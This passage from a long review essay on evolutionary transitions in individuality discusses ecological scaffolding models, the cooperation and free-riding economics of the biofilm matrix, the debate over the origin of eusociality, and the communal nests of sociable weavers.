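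In some cases, this resilience may only delay the return to fast growth. With *S* at 12 and *T* at 10, the population went back to fast growth, but with *T* at 9 the return was so slow that it was still incomplete after 30,000 generations. Bourrat reports signs that slow growth can last indefinitely in other combinations, but calls the analysis preliminary. He also concedes that a single mutation producing a very fast-growing cell would destroy the collectives, unless they had evolved a way to eliminate such mutants.

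Bourrat removes only some of the conditions imposed from outside, lifting the ban on movement but keeping the patchy food supply and the periodic change that lets groups send out founders. The runs show that stickiness can replace a barrier, but not that collectives can do without any outside structure.

### A landscape with two peaks

In *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024) set out more generally when a trait should persist after the conditions imposed from outside are removed. They use a fitness landscape, in which height represents how well a trait does. Small mutations and selection move a population uphill until it reaches a peak. If the landscape has two peaks, a population on the lower one can't reach the higher one, because it would first have to cross the valley between them.

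A scaffold can temporarily remove the lower peak, so that the population climbs the higher one. When the scaffold goes, the valley reappears, but the population is now on the other side of it. Physicists call this kind of dependence on past conditions hysteresis. It requires three things:

- Without the scaffold, both the solitary and the collective way of life are stable.
- With the scaffold, the solitary way of life is unstable.
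- The scaffold lasts long enough for the population to cross to the collective side of the valley.

Doulcier and colleagues test this on a network of patches that each hold *R* units of food. Whenever a cell uses a unit, it either duplicates or leaves to look for an empty patch. When the food runs out, everything on the patch dies and the patch refills.

In the simplest version, a cell duplicates with a fixed probability. Each patch size then has a single best probability, which is higher in richer patches. If the patches change size and then change back, the probability does too, so the scaffold has no lasting effect.

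In the second version, cells can sense whether they are alone. A trait θ gives the probability *p* of duplicating:

*p* = θ if the cell is alone

*p* = 1 − θ if it has company

At θ = 0.5, the presence of other cells does not affect whether a cell duplicates or leaves. At θ = 1, a cell always duplicates when alone and always leaves when other cells are present. Two units of food then produce one emigrant, so a patch produces *R*/2 emigrants and wastes almost nothing.

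With *R* = 100, the landscape has peaks at θ ≈ 0.41 and θ = 1 and a valley whose lowest point is at about 0.66. Partial coordination does so badly there because, at θ = 2/3, a group shrinks more often than it grows, and its last cell soon leaves. Even with unlimited food, the group would use only 9 units on average and produce 5 emigrants, so most of the 100 units usually go unused. At θ = 0.41, only about one founder in six starts a group that keeps growing, but such a group uses up the whole patch and sends out nearly 40 emigrants. These groups alone bring the average to nearly 7 emigrants per founder, compared with 50 under perfect coordination (θ = 1).

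In a patch of 20 units, a growing group gains much less, because the food runs out while many of its members are still there. The lower peak disappears, as it does in any patch smaller than about 39 units, and selection favours ever better coordination.

In the removal runs, Doulcier and colleagues started the trait θ at 0.5 in patches of 100 units and let it settle near 0.41. They then reduced the patches to 20 units for a time before restoring them to 100. θ continued to 1 and stayed there if the period in small patches had been long enough, but fell back to 0.41 if it had been short. Intermediate periods could produce either result because the necessary mutations occur at random times.

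This makes any removal test harder to interpret. If a collective falls apart when experimenters remove its scaffold, its members may have no stable collective way of life available to them, or the experimenters may have removed the scaffold too soon. Doulcier and colleagues suggest distinguishing these possibilities by keeping the scaffold longer and trying other patch sizes.

A local scaffold doesn't have to be temporary. In another simulation, 980 patches formed a gradient from rich to poor, and uncoordinated cells started at the rich end. Coordination evolved only in patches that were small enough to favour it but large enough to sustain a population. Coordinated cells then spread back into the rich patches and outcompeted their ancestors. Doulcier and colleagues call such areas "Goldilocks zones" and suggest that transitions could have started in rare ones, such as mineral pores in hydrothermal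 vents, and their products then spread widely.

The collectives in these simulations are tiny, with only one or two cells at a time in a perfectly coordinated patch and an average maximum of about four when some assumptions are relaxed. With many more cells, the hysteresis tends to disappear. The model also ignores migration into occupied patches, which could make coordination harder to evolve and retain. The model is therefore good evidence that a scaffold's effect can outlast the scaffold, though only weak evidence that this happens in a group the size of an animal's body or an insect colony.

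### When the members build the scaffold

If slow growth or coordination persists in these models, the scaffold is no longer maintaining it. A collective could instead keep its scaffold by building it itself, and the scaffold would continue to affect selection for as long as members renewed it. Bourrat and colleagues propose a way this could start.

Cells feeding on a patch of food produce waste, which builds up at the patch's edge. This buildup traps cells, much as can happen in biofilms, which are layers of microbes in a shared matrix. It also sharpens the boundaries between groups, and each enclosed group now faces the conditions that the earlier models imposed from outside. Selection might then favour traits that let the group use a second food that solitary cells can't exploit, which would make staying together beneficial in the long term.

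Bourrat had sketched a similar process in 2022, in which a barrier of waste or dead cells also keeps outsiders out. At first, the barrier harms the cells that make it by trapping them with a dwindling food supply. But it also creates conditions that could allow long-term dispersal between patches and the policing of group members to evolve, which could not happen among free-living cells.

The proposal makes the scaffolding account rely less on luck. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) reports Watson and colleagues' objection that the account depends on fortunate outside conditions. They accept, however, that selection among groups may continue after those conditions end if the members' adaptations maintain the population structure. Cells that wall themselves in provide some of the conditions from the beginning, though by accident.

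Bourrat and colleagues offer the idea as a scenario for future formal models, without equations or simulations of their own. The scenario meets the first condition, because the members make the wall, and plausibly the third, because confinement changes which traits succeed. Whether it meets the second is less certain, because a cell that escapes to found a new group leaves the old wall behind, and its descendants have to build another before they scatter.

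The fourth condition is the most doubtful. If waste comes from feeding and the wall favours slower growth, the favoured cells may produce less waste. The wall would then select against its own construction, and the population might settle at a thin wall or alternate between thick and thin ones. If the wall were instead built from a secretion that took resources to make, the free-rider problem would arise, though less severely if a single cell founded each group. A model could test these possibilities by letting growth and wall-building evolve separately and repeating the removal test on the walls over many generations.

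Bourrat and colleagues argue that free riding is a secondary problem in the scaffolding account, where the main puzzle is how collectives come to vary, reproduce and inherit at all. But they accept that endogenization succeeds only if members suppress conflict. A scaffold may therefore postpone the problem of free riding more than solve it, particularly if cells from different founders can mix once the scaffold is removed.

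### Inside or outside the collective

Whether a structure outside a group's members can help make the group an individual is disputed. The philosopher Ellen Clarke argues that an evolutionary individual needs two kinds of "individuating mechanisms". Demarcation mechanisms keep collectives distinct from one another, and policing mechanisms limit conflict within them. As Bourrat quotes her, Clarke was agnostic in 2013 about whether these must lie inside the individual. She suggested that mechanisms in the environment may be enough, especially early in a transition, if they are "stable enough that their effect is heritable".

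Bourrat agrees that outside mechanisms can start a transition, but holds that collectives must internalize them to complete it. He distinguishes three cases:

| Why the collective appears to vary, reproduce and inherit | Bourrat's term |
|---|---|
| An observer chose to group the members that way | Pseudo-Darwinian |
| The environment groups them | Darwinian-like |
| Internal mechanisms group them and give some resilience | Darwinian |

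One of his reasons comes from a hypothetical case in which deer form herds only because grass grows in patches, and faster herds escape predators and leave more offspring. The environment separates the herds, and they vary, reproduce and pass on their speed. But as George Williams observed, a fast herd is only a herd of fast deer. Selection on individual deer explains everything that happens, so calling the herd an individual seems wrong.

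This example is weaker than it looks. Bourrat admits in a footnote that the herds have no policing mechanism, so Clarke's criteria would exclude them too. He also grants that the problem does not arise for the patches in the 2020 model, where cells affect one another through their shared food.

Bourrat's other reason, resilience, is stronger. If the environment alone holds a collective together, a small change in the environment can end the collective. Judging individuality by resilience makes it a matter of degree, since no collective withstands every disturbance. Radiation can cause cancer in animals, for example, and he accepts that requiring complete resilience would be too strict.

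Structures that the members build are hard to place in this scheme. Bourrat and colleagues observe that the boundary between inside and outside moves during a transition. The material a single-celled organism secretes is part of its surroundings, but biologists count the matrix between an animal's cells as part of the animal. Mollusc shells are another example, and in some cephalopods, the group that includes squid, the shell has moved inside the body. Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, likewise argue that reproducing systems tend to "hybridize" with components of their environment.

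Bourrat's remarks suggest a way to decide such cases. He doubts that an outside mechanism could stay stable for long unless some internal property controlled it, and he says such control would make the mechanism at least partly internal. On this reasoning, a wall's location matters less than whether inherited traits of the members keep renewing it. If something destroys the wall and the members rebuild it, the collective has the kind of resilience Bourrat requires, even though the wall is outside every cell.

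Clarke's and Bourrat's positions would still differ on a durable wall that shelters its builders' descendants after those descendants have lost the ability to build. The wall might satisfy Clarke because its effect is stable enough to pass from one generation to the next. But the collective would be only Darwinian-like by Bourrat's criterion, since its members could not replace the wall.

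## The biofilm matrix

Most bacteria in nature live in biofilms, and the matrix they secrete is the best-studied structure that cells build around themselves. The matrix takes resources to make, unlike the wall of waste in Bourrat and colleagues' scenario.

The matrix contains proteins, DNA, RNA and long chains of sugars. Microbiologists call these secreted polymers extracellular polymeric substances, or EPS. The mix varies among bacteria. *Salmonella enterica*, a cause of food poisoning, relies mainly on cellulose and a protein fibre called curli, while one much-studied strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects wounds and lungs, relies on a sugar polymer called Pel. According to *Friends or Foes*, a gram of wet biofilm can hold between 100 million and 100 billion cells.

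The matrix protects cells and glues them to a surface and to one another. Bharathi, Srinandan and Subramanian (2023), in *Sharing the matrix*, exposed *Salmonella* colonies to an antibiotic at 200 times the concentration that normally stops growth. Normal colonies lost no measurable number of cells, but colonies of a mutant without a matrix lost more than 90 per cent. On a rocking platform, the normal colonies were still intact after three hours, whereas the mutant's had fallen apart within two.

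The matrix also slows the escape of molecules. The cholera bacterium, *Vibrio cholerae*, can feed on chitin from crustacean shells by releasing enzymes that digest it outside the cell. Bruger and Waters (2015), in *Sharing the sandbox*, report that a biofilm on chitin retains enough of these enzymes for its cells to live on the digested chitin, while cells that form no biofilm lose more of the enzymes to the surrounding water.

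Making a matrix diverts energy and nutrients from growth, but it is hard to say how much. Nadell, Ricaurte and colleagues (2017), in *Flow environment and matrix structure interact to determine spatial competition*, compared normal *P. aeruginosa* with a mutant unable to make Pel. The mutant grew slightly faster in shaken liquid, though the difference was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Cells in shaken liquid may make little Pel, so making it could slow growth more in a biofilm.

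Whether non-producers displace producers depends on which cells benefit from the matrix. If it benefited every nearby cell equally, it would be a public good like the burrow, and non-producers would displace producers.

### How a matrix can favour its producers

Biologists long assumed that biofilms need a high level of cooperation, because one cell's polymer is available to its neighbours. Foster and Xavier (2007), in *Cooperation and conflict in microbial biofilms*, examined this assumption with a simulation that tracks every cell. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* describes such models, in which each cell grows according to the nutrients that diffuse to it, divides at a certain size, and shifts until it no longer overlaps its neighbours. Strains that secrete different amounts of polymer can then compete in the same simulated film.

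A matrix can favour its producers in several ways that build on one another. First, it keeps daughter cells beside their mothers, so the producers create their own assortment and whatever a producer secretes goes mainly to its own clones.

Polymer also takes up space. Suppose a cell that produces polymer and one that doesn't start side by side at the bottom of a film. The non-producer's line divides four times and forms a stack of 16 cells. The producer's line divides only three times, but each of its 8 cells is accompanied by three times its own volume of polymer, so its stack is 32 cell-heights tall. If oxygen reaches only the top 10 cell-heights of the film, only the producer's uppermost descendants can still grow.

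Without the oxygen shortage, the non-producer would have twice as many descendants. *Impact of spatial distribution on the development of mutualism in microbes* reports the same dependence in simulations, where producers outcompete non-producers if there is a gradient of oxygen or food, although secretion slows their growth at first. Without a gradient, growth rate alone decides the outcome and non-producers win, but the review describes such conditions as unrealistic.

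As clusters of producers become denser, they also shut out other cells. When Nadell and colleagues grew their two *P. aeruginosa* strains together on a flat surface under flowing liquid, the producers kept most non-producers out of their clusters, apart from some at the edges. The liquid leaving the chamber contained a disproportionate number of non-producers, which suggests that producers were displacing them from the surface. Finally, a dense cluster retains its enzymes, so a public good that would drift away in open water mostly benefits clones of the cells that made it.

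Cells that secrete polymer can outcompete cells that don't without making the biofilm as a whole more productive. *The Evolution of Quorum Sensing in Bacterial Biofilms*, a simulation study that builds on Foster and Xavier's, includes a strain that turns polymer secretion on and off by quorum sensing. Its cells release a signal molecule and use the molecule's concentration to gauge how crowded they are. In nine-day simulations, this strain invaded films of non-secreting cells, but non-secreting cells could not invade its films. Yet films made up only of the secreting strain had a lower average fitness than films of non-secreting cells, because polymer used material that could have gone into growth.

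This is the reverse of the burrow, where idlers do better than diggers in any mixed group but groups of diggers do best. However, the comparison is based on growth, and according to the same study, a matrix may also protect the whole film against outside threats. Exposure to antibiotics, for example, could reverse the ranking of the two kinds of film.

### The cost in dispersal

Nadell and Bassler (2011), in *A fitness trade-off between local competition and dispersal in Vibrio cholerae biofilms*, tested the idea on living bacteria by growing two strains together in microfluidic devices, which are tiny chambers with liquid flowing through them. The strains were identical except that only one secreted polymer. The polymer mainly benefited the producers' own clonemates, and the producers won the competition on the surface but were worse at dispersing to new places.

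A producer's fitness therefore depends only partly on local success. Displacing neighbours should matter most on a surface that lasts for many generations. Where surfaces are short-lived, such as scraps of food in the sea, a strain that resists displacement but rarely leaves may lose to one that is always among the first to arrive elsewhere. This trade-off may explain why some wild strains make no matrix despite its advantages.

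Bacteria can limit the drawbacks of living in a matrix by leaving it when conditions change. Bridges, Fei and Bassler searched for *V. cholerae* mutants that could not disperse and found that leaving a biofilm requires signalling, enzymes that break down the matrix, and the ability to move (*Identification of signaling pathways, matrix-digestion enzymes, and motility components*, 2020). A Yale team led by Alexis Moreau found that cells also change their surfaces as the biofilm ages, so that the matrix repels them instead of attracting them. Moreau said this helps the bacteria disperse as groups (quoted in AZoLifeSciences, *New Insights into Biofilm Formation and Dispersal*, 2025).

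### When the matrix helps non-producers

The advantage of producing Pel also depends on how liquid moves through the biofilm. Nadell and colleagues put producers and non-producers into two kinds of chamber. One was a plain channel with smooth flow. The other contained columns whose sizes and spacing imitated soil, so the liquid wound around them. They started with different proportions of the two strains and measured how these had changed after 72 hours. In a separate experiment, they stopped the flow in the plain channel.

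| Chamber | Strain that gained |
|---|---|
| Plain channel with flow | Producers, whatever their starting share |
| Plain channel without flow | Non-producers, from an equal start |
| Soil-like channel with flow | Producers if they started below about 60 per cent, non-producers if producers started above it |

In the soil-like chamber, producers lost ground when they made up more than about 60 per cent of the mixture and gained ground when they made up less, so the two strains should settle into a lasting mixture near that proportion. Nadell and colleagues inferred this outcome rather than observing it, because the light needed for repeated imaging harmed the cells.

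The researchers found few non-producers in streamers, the strands of matrix that trail into the current and catch passing cells, so streamers were unlikely to explain how non-producers survived. They then released fluorescent beads into the liquid to see where it was still flowing. Producers grew equally well in open and blocked areas, while non-producers grew mostly where the producers' biofilm had blocked the flow. Moving liquid tears non-producers off a surface, and non-producers grown alone did not clog the chamber, so they depended on sheltered spots that producers had made.

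This is unusually direct evidence that a matrix changes selection on the cells around it. Holding on benefits matrix producers in moving water, but once the space is clogged it puts them at a disadvantage, because they spend resources on it when nothing is pulling them away. Producers persist in the soil-like chamber because their biofilm never blocks all of it.

### When cells share the matrix

In other biofilms, non-producers get the benefit without any change in the current. The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* forms pellicles, biofilms that float on the surface of a liquid. Their matrix consists mainly of a sugar polymer and the protein TasA. In *Privatization of Biofilm Matrix in Structurally Heterogeneous Biofilms*, Otto, Martin and colleagues (2020) mixed equal numbers of normal cells and mutants and counted them after 24 and 48 hours.

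Mutants without the sugar polymer did as well as normal cells in the pellicle and outcompeted them in the liquid underneath. Mutants without TasA clearly lost to normal cells in the pellicle. Within one biofilm, the polymer behaves much like a public good, while TasA mostly benefits the cells that make it. Together, the two mutants can make up for each other's deficiency and form a normal-looking pellicle.

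Genetically identical *B. subtilis* cells also differ in how much matrix they make. After sixteen hours of growth, about 61 per cent of cells had switched on the genes for the polymer and 66 per cent those for TasA. When Otto and colleagues shook mature pellicles with glass sand, part of each pellicle broke up into single cells and part stayed in tough clumps. The clumps contained more matrix-producing cells, so producers keep some of the benefit even among clones. The inactive cells aren't free riders in the evolutionary sense, because they carry the same genes as the producers and their offspring can switch production back on.

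In *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, by contrast, free riding can destroy the biofilm. Otto and colleagues cite an experiment in which a non-producer evolved within the population and exploited the matrix until the biofilm collapsed. The producers in such experiments are "wrinkly spreaders", which secrete extra matrix and stick tightly to their neighbours. Bruger and Waters note that this stickiness usually slows the producers' growth, so a mutant that stops secreting has an immediate advantage.

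Yet Nadell and colleagues list *P. fluorescens* among the species that keep most of their matrix private and use it to smother or push aside other cells. Both descriptions may be correct, because whether the matrix is private may depend on the setting as well as the species. On a solid surface, a producer's polymer can push its own descendants into a better position. A floating mat holds up every cell in it, including those that add weight but produce no polymer.

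Living in a biofilm does not always reduce conflict over other public goods either. *War and peace*, a review of social behaviour in infections, reports that free riders in *P. aeruginosa* reduce population growth more in biofilms than in liquid. They also weaken the biofilm's structure and make it more vulnerable to antibiotics.

Sharing matrix materials can help a biofilm survive. Bharathi and colleagues combined two *Salmonella* mutants, one making only cellulose and the other only curli. After antibiotic treatment, the cellulose-only colonies had lost 30 per cent of their cells and the curli-only colonies 10 per cent, but the mixed colonies had lost hardly any. Colonies that mixed normal cells with mutants lacking both materials also resisted a predatory bacterium better than those mutants did alone. However, the mixture of specialists did not match the normal strain, as it fell apart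 on a rocking platform by the third hour. Bharathi and colleagues suggest that the two materials lay in layers in the mixed colonies instead of being interwoven. These tests measured whole colonies, so they don't show which cells gained more from sharing.

### What keeps a matrix private

How far a matrix component travels is one of the main influences on who benefits from it. Polymer that stays attached to the cell surface benefits the cell and its closest neighbours, while a protein that diffuses can be used by cells further away. Even in *V. cholerae*, where producers usually outcompete non-producers, non-producers can exploit some matrix proteins, but only within a limited distance of the clusters that make them. *Impact of spatial distribution on the development of mutualism in microbes* reports simulations in which slow diffusion of public goods likewise favours cooperation, as do longer-lasting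 goods and flat colonies.

Whether neighbours share a matrix's benefits probably also depends on the kind of benefit. One lineage gains a better position in an oxygen gradient at another's expense, so that benefit is private almost by definition. Neighbours can more easily share buoyancy and protection from a predator. One polymer could provide both kinds of benefit, so calling a matrix simply public or private is misleading.

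The neighboring cells also matter, since sharing does little harm among descendants of a single founder. In *Extracellular Polymeric Substance Production and Aggregated Bacteria Colonization Influence the Competition*, Jayathilake, Jana and colleagues (2017) therefore vary whether single cells or clumps colonize the surface in their simulations. They also expect the production rate and nutrient supply to affect which strain wins.

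Finally, cells can limit their secretion of a shared good to times when making it barely slows their growth. Bruger and Waters describe how *P. aeruginosa* makes rhamnolipids, molecules that help a population swarm over a surface, only when it has more carbon than it can use with the nitrogen available. In a swarming experiment, non-producers gained no advantage over producers. Rhamnolipids don't hold the matrix together, but cells could protect matrix production in the same way if they made the polymer mainly from surplus carbon.

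### Biofilm as a refuge

*Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* (Lynn, De Leenheer and Dalziel, 2025) models how a biofilm might save a population of bacteria from its free riders. The bacteria live in a chemostat, a vessel with food flowing in and liquid flowing out at a constant rate. Cooperators release an enzyme that makes the food digestible, and they can stick to the vessel wall and form a biofilm. They use a fraction *Q* of their energy for these activities and the remaining 1 − *Q* for growth. Free riders use all their energy for growth, but they starve without the enzyme.

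The biofilm retains some of its enzyme, so the cooperators in it have better access to food. Cooperators and enzyme also leak from the biofilm into the liquid, where they replace what free riders and the outflow remove.

Without a biofilm, all 500,000 simulations that included free riders ended in collapse. To isolate the effect of free riding, Lynn and colleagues then chose 100,000 sets of conditions in which cooperators could live both in the liquid and in a biofilm, and added free riders to each. Cooperators and free riders coexisted in 74.2 per cent of these runs, and free riders died out in 13.1 per cent. The population collapsed in only 56 runs, generally because too few cells stuck to the wall to replace those that detached. Most of the remaining eighth of runs had less clear outcomes, such as a stable biofilm beside almost empty liquid.

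The researchers had already excluded conditions in which cooperators couldn't survive by themselves, so these percentages don't estimate how often biofilms save cooperation in nature. A more important limitation is that free riders in the model never enter the biofilm. Lynn and colleagues acknowledge that non-producers invade real biofilms, but argue that patches of only cooperators would have a similar effect. The model therefore shows what a refuge can do for a population, assuming free riders can't enter it.

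The model also assumes that one mutation eliminates both enzyme and matrix, because quorum sensing controls both. This is realistic for mutants that lose quorum sensing. But the model omits cells that stop making enzyme and keep making matrix, which could live in the biofilm by relying on their neighbours' enzyme.

Lynn and colleagues call this environmental engineering rather than niche construction because they do not study its effect on selection. The model supports the claim that a biofilm can maintain a cooperative population, but by their own account it does not support the claim that a biofilm selects for one.

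### When free riders help producers

In *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* (Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), free riders make cooperation more likely to survive. The main model consists of groups of producers and non-producers, who are the free riders. Each group splits in two when it reaches *K* members. In every group, non-producers multiply *b* times as fast as producers.

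At each step, one group dies with probability *μ*, however many groups there are. A group with more producers is less likely to be the one that dies. This is a relative advantage, because producers shift the risk to other groups without reducing the total number of deaths.

A larger population is safer in this model, because the same number of deaths is spread over more groups. When deaths are rare, a population of a single type needs roughly this many groups to grow:

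*N* = 2*μK*²*H* / (*b*(*K* − 1)), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*K* − 1)

With *K* = 20 and *μ* = 0.5, producers alone (*b* = 1) need about 75 groups to survive, while non-producers that multiply four times as fast need about 19. Producers starting alone with 30 groups would probably die out. In a mixed population, the non-producers multiply quickly and make the population large enough for producers to survive. The producers' groups then gradually replace those of the non-producers.

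This succeeds only with room for enough groups. When Babajanyan and colleagues ran these values with space for just 45 groups, producers displaced the non-producers and then the whole population died out. The result also depends on the relative advantage. When producers reduced the total number of deaths, their survival no longer depended on non-producers.

A constant number of deaths is an extreme assumption, so Babajanyan and colleagues also simulated a biofilm of up to about 500 cells in which only cells at the exposed top die. As the biofilm grows, a smaller fraction of its cells is exposed. Producers pull on their neighbours much more strongly but divide five times more slowly. A single non-producer founded a biofilm in 72 of 100 runs, compared with 19 for a single producer. But when one cell in an established biofilm of non-producers mutated into a producer, its descendants took over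 in 99 of 100 runs.

The free riders are thus good at settling new places, which the producers then take over. Nadell and Bassler found a similar trade-off in living *V. cholerae*, but there the producers were poor at dispersing, whereas here they are poor at establishing themselves after they arrive.

The result depends partly on the rule for attraction, which averages the stickiness of the two cells. Two producers attract each other 100 times as strongly as two non-producers do, and a mixed pair about 50 times as strongly. Non-producers therefore gain only about half as much extra attraction from a neighbouring producer as producers do. A matrix that held all cells equally would be a harder test. The fivefold slower division is also a much larger penalty than Nadell and colleagues measured for Pel, though they measured it outside a biofilm. Babajanyan and colleagues do not claim to predict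 how any particular biofilm behaves, and they note that their models never produce lasting coexistence, which does occur in some real populations.

### Selection for producers or for organized collectives

A biofilm clearly meets the first of the four conditions, because its cells secrete the matrix. It meets the second by renewal, since each cell inherits the matrix around it from earlier generations in the same biofilm, though cells that leave must build a new one. The *P. aeruginosa* experiments provide the best evidence for the third, because blocked flow changed which strain gained.

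The fourth condition holds in some settings but not others. When producers outcompete non-producers on a surface, selection keeps the trait that builds the matrix. In still liquid or a floating mat, non-producers can gain instead. In the model of group size, the two parts of the condition have to become linked, but here the same trait builds the matrix and holds the collective together.

Experimenters could test whether the matrix keeps polymer producers common by adding matrix-digesting enzymes to some populations over many generations. If it does, producers in those populations should decline, because they would still spend resources making polymer but lose most of its benefit.

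Even where producers outcompete non-producers, the evidence mostly concerns competition between cell lineages. The quorum-sensing simulations show that producers can spread even though a biofilm of producers grows less well than one of non-producers. By Lewontin's requirements, selection could favour organized collectives only if whole biofilms differed in how their cells are arranged or divide the work, and if those differences were heritable and affected the biofilms' fitness.

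Bruger and Waters describe five types of cell in a biofilm of *B. subtilis*, each in its own region. But they call division of labour in biofilms controversial, because cells locked into making matrix form a robust biofilm in the laboratory without the other types. They suspect that such a uniform biofilm would do worse in nature. *Individual-based modeling unravels spatial and social interactions in bacterial communities* describes a simulation of *B. subtilis* in which some cells make the sugar polymer and others make TasA. Dividing the work reduced the burden on each cell and made biofilm formation more efficient. An unequal ratio of the two types emerged without anyone setting it. The gain in efficiency is a clearer benefit of organization than stickiness alone, but the simulation doesn't show that whole biofilms pass the ratio on.

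The philosophers Marc Ereshefsky and Makmiller Pedroso have argued since 2013 that biofilms are individuals, even when they contain several species. In their view, a biofilm interacts as a whole with its environment because its cells exchange signals and genes and share a matrix. They reject the requirement, emphasized by Godfrey-Smith, that a collective reproduce through a bottleneck such as a single cell. Ellen Clarke replied in 2016 that selection acts mainly on the cells and that the case for multispecies biofilms as evolutionary individuals is weak.

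Clarke's position fits the evidence better for mixed biofilms, because cells that arrive and leave separately give a new biofilm no clear parent. A biofilm of one strain is a stronger candidate, especially if its cells leave in groups. Researchers could test this by founding some biofilms from such groups and others from separated cells of the same strain. If the cells in the group-founded biofilms were arranged more like those in the parent biofilms than the cells in the others were, the groups would be passing on some of the biofilm's organization as well as the cells' genes.

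## Shared nests of ants and birds

An animal that stays in the nest where it was born can keep using it, unlike a cell that leaves a biofilm and has to make new matrix. In most species the young soon leave the nest. Where they stay, as in ants and a few birds, the nest houses a collective whose later members extend it, defend it and sometimes inherit it.

### Why staying can pay

Building a nest takes time and energy, and a lone builder may die before her young are grown. A daughter who stays with her mother does not have to build a nest and avoids some of this risk. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality*, a 2025 paper on insects such as bees and wasps, describes the benefit as a kind of insurance, since nestmates can finish rearing the young of a female who dies.

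Suppose a female wasp who leaves the nest has an even chance of surviving to rear four young, so she rears two on average. If she stays, three more of her mother's young survive. Hamilton's rule weights each of these young by its relatedness to her.

| What the daughter does | Extra young | Average relatedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 2 of her own | 1/2 | 1 |
| Stays with a mother who mated once | 3 full siblings | 1/2 | 1.5 |
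| Stays with a mother who mated with many males | 3 half-siblings | 1/4 | 0.75 |

With full siblings, staying is better even if she saves only slightly more than two. With half-siblings, leaving is better unless she might inherit the nest. If she has a one-in-five chance of later taking it over and rearing four young of her own there, that adds 0.2 × 4 × 1/2 = 0.4, which raises her total to 1.15 and makes staying the better choice.

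Fu and colleagues inferred from a 2015 model that producing workers is risky because it delays the production of young that will breed. Field and Toyoizumi (2019), in *The evolution of eusociality*, revised the model so that workers inherit the egg-laying role when the queen dies and each extra worker makes the nest a little more productive. With these changes, producing workers was no longer risky. They consider both assumptions better supported by evidence than the ones they replaced.

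### Whether the nest came before the colony

In eusocial species, such as ants, honeybees and termites, some adults breed while others mostly give up breeding and care for the young. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) argue in *The evolution of eusociality* that "the advantage of a defensible nest" drove the evolution of this way of life, especially when the nest took a lot of work to build and was close to food. They regard the close relatedness of colony members as mainly a consequence of eusociality.

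Their evidence comes partly from comparing species. In every group with surviving species at an early stage of eusociality, from wasps and thrips to sponge-dwelling shrimps and naked mole rats, colonies built and occupied defensible nests. Wilson had noted the same pattern earlier. By contrast, beetles of the genus *Pselaphacus* lead their larvae to food but have no such nest, and this kind of care has never given rise to eusociality. Close relatedness alone doesn't seem to be enough either. None of the about 70,000 known species of parasitoid wasps and their relatives is eusocial, although they share the genetic system that makes full sisters in ants unusually closely related.

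Nowak and colleagues propose that the ancestor was a solitary female who built a nest and fed or guarded her larvae there until they matured, and that a mutation then stopped some daughters from leaving. The mutation didn't have to create new behaviour, because a division of labour could follow almost at once. When researchers forced certain solitary bees together, the bees divided up foraging, tunnelling and guarding. A solitary bee tends to finish one task before starting the next, so a bee that finds a task already being done may move on to another.

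In the mathematical model, a gene has two versions, *A* and *a*. Females carry two copies and males carry one. A daughter with two *a* copies stays as a worker with probability *q*, and all other daughters leave. A mother can therefore have workers only if she carries at least one *a* and has mated with an *a* male. When *a* makes up 1 per cent of copies and mating is random, about 2 in 10,000 matings meet both conditions.

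A queen with workers lays more eggs and is less likely to die, because the workers forage for her and help guard the nest. Nowak and colleagues found that *a* could invade a solitary population only if these advantages were large and appeared while colonies were still small, and only if *q* fell within a range that was sometimes narrow. Once common, however, *a* could resist the solitary version more easily. This resembles the hysteresis in Doulcier and colleagues' model of scaffolded cells, where a collective way of life could persist under conditions in which it would not have evolved.

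Patrick Abbot and colleagues replied in 2011. According to Woodford's *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (2019), 137 biologists signed the response. They defended inclusive fitness, the measure behind the totals in the table above, as a general theory that had long made successful predictions, for example about the sex ratios of insect colonies.

A more specific objection is that the 2010 model always assumed high relatedness, so it could hardly show that relatedness was unimportant. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, allowed lower relatedness and found that relatedness was a cause of eusociality. They also questioned whether eusociality is as hard to evolve as the model suggests. In the model, daughters stay with a fixed probability even if the nest already has all the workers it can use, which wastes many of them. They therefore tested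 rules under which a daughter stays only while the colony is below a certain size.

Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, answered that these additions described hypothetical situations with no bearing on how eusociality evolved. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) responded in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, a title that suggests a possible compromise. They understood Nowak and Allen to be claiming now only that, if relatedness is high and constant, other factors determine which species become eusocial. That already follows from Hamilton's rule, since only the costs and benefits can then vary. The wider argument over inclusive fitness continues, and Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend the concept against a newer proposed replacement.

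The two sides disagree less about the order of events than about their cause. Kin-selection theorists can accept that solitary mothers nested before any daughter stayed to help. Comparing species supports that order well, but it can't separate the nest's effect from the family's, because Nowak and colleagues accept that every eusocial colony grows by adding offspring. In the wasp example, changing either the survival of lone nesters or the number of the mother's mates can reverse the daughter's best choice. The evidence therefore suggests that the nest came before the organized colony, but it doesn't show that the nest made relatedness unimportant.

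If this is right, a single mother built each of the first nests, so they did not meet the condition that members of a collective build the structure. They were closer to an ecological scaffold, although they came from the mother's inherited habit rather than from a tide or a patch of food. Once daughters stayed and helped to build, the colony was making its own scaffold.

### The sociable weaver's thatch

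Sociable weavers, small birds of southern Africa, have no sterile workers, so a bird that neglects the nest can use the energy it saves to breed. Colonies range from five birds to more than 300. They build the largest communal nests of any bird, with separate chambers for families and a few single birds under a common thatch. The birds have to build and maintain this thatch separately from the chambers.

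The thatch supports the chambers, shelters the birds from predators and evens out the temperature inside, especially in chambers deep within it. It is therefore a public good, and parts of it can collapse if too few birds work on it. In *Cooperative investment in public goods is kin directed in communal nests*, van Dijk, Kaden and colleagues (2014) watched marked birds at 23 colonies, mostly outside the breeding season, to learn which ones worked on the thatch, and used blood samples to estimate how closely the birds were related.

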